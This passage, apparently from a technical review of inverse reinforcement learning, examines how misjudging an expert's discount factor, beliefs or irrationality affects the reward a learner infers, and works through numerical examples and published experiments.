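where K is the divergence defined above. With unlimited data the proof is short. The learner picks the reward that minimises K, and K is never negative, so the true reward's K exceeds the minimum by at most K(true reward). Because of the curvature, that excess is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards.

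For the impatient expert, with delayed rewards between 0 and 4, c is 0.059 and K at the true reward is 0.67, so the squared error can be at most 22. The actual squared error is 11. The theorem guarantees little here because the expert's discount factor of 0.5 is far from the 0.9 that the learner assumes. If the expert's discount factor were 0.89, the learner would infer a reward of 3.87 instead of 4. Hong and colleagues also bound K directly from the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, but these bounds are loose. For the impatient expert, their bound on K is 128, while the actual value is 0.67.

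Strong concavity is a restrictive assumption. If action values are linear in the parameters, a choice among k actions provides curvature in at most k − 1 directions, so the condition fails when there are more than k − 1 parameters. The short proof needs curvature only on average over the states, which is easier to achieve, but this average is still zero in directions that demonstrations cannot determine. Hong and colleagues assume no such directions exist, while Skalse and Abate's examples for discount factors and transition probabilities rely on them. This is the main reason the two groups draw such different conclusions.

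The experiments of Hong and colleagues follow the same pattern, each with one unknown number. In three gridworlds, the unknown was the value of a goal that the demonstrator could reach only by passing traps. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the demonstrator's behaviour approached the model's.

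Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and used it as the demonstrator, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play to this policy. The error in the reward fell along the way, with no sudden failure between the two models. But the final model matches the demonstrator perfectly, so the test does not show that an ordinary improvement in a human model would reduce the error.

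### Inferring the expert's errors

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert harmed reward inference far more than the expert's biases did when the learner modelled them correctly. They tested this on random decision processes and a simulated driving task. In one of their gridworlds, an expert that plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond its planning range. A learner that assumes the expert has full foresight concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

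An obvious remedy is to infer the bias together with the reward. Suppose the learner considers discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely for the impatient expert. After unlimited demonstrations of the one choice, the posterior has two peaks, at delayed rewards of 4 and 0.69. The peak at 4 gets 85% of the probability under a flat prior on the delayed reward, but only 0.25% under a standard normal prior. The demonstrations don't show which peak is correct, but the posterior no longer excludes the true reward.

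A second task can identify both the discount factor and the reward. If the learner also sees the expert choose with a delay of one step, it can infer that the delayed reward is worth 2 after one step and 0.5 after three. Only a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 4 fit both values. The learner has to assume that the delay changes nothing else about the reward, and that the expert discounts by a constant factor per step. If the expert instead divides a reward by 1 + t when it is t steps away, a reward of 4 is worth 2 after one step and 1 after three. A constant discount factor of 0.71 and a reward of 2.83 fit these two values perfectly, so the learner needs a third delay to detect the error.

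Tasks with known rewards can reveal α in the same way. If two actions differ in value by 1 and α is 1, 100 choices give an estimate of α with a standard error of about 0.23. The estimate carries over to another task only if the expert takes the same care there. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn more general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

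*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) infers the expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment works. The prior favours beliefs that predict the observed transitions well, and a parameter λ sets the strength of this preference. A large λ expresses the assumption that the expert probably understands the environment. The parameter is necessary because either a high reward or a false belief that success is likely can explain the same risky action.

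Wei and colleagues tested three values of λ on a 5 × 5 grid with a single goal. They expressed the reward as a probability for each cell, and the probability at the goal should be 1. Their estimate for the goal was 0.21 for λ = 0.001, 0.43 for λ = 0.5 and 0.41 for λ = 10. With the smallest λ, the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. On simulated robots, their two algorithms outperformed the other methods in six of nine settings.

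These results support the method for learning from limited data about the environment. They provide little evidence about biased experts, because Wei and colleagues did not try to recover false beliefs in the experiments and leave biased human demonstrators to future work. A large λ would attribute accurate beliefs to an expert who doesn't have them, while a small λ leaves the beliefs and the reward hard to separate. The method also returns only the most probable combination of beliefs and reward. Wei and colleagues say that existing techniques could approximate the full posterior, which would show how much of this ambiguity remains.

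*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, instead of a model of how experts err. Its feasible set contains every reward under which no demonstrator exceeds its limit. If the limits are correct, the true reward is in this set. When the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal, the set is close to the one an optimal expert would give. The paper proves that even then, maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep an error that does not shrink.

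The impatient expert shows the drawback of this protection. Judged with a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 1.19 on average by taking the immediate reward too often. With a declared limit of 1.2, and ignoring the paper's scaling of rewards, the set contains every delayed reward from about −3.0 to 4.0. This range includes the true reward, but the apprentice cannot determine from it whether to wait. With a limit of 0.5, the set ends at about 2.5 and excludes the true reward, as the posterior did.
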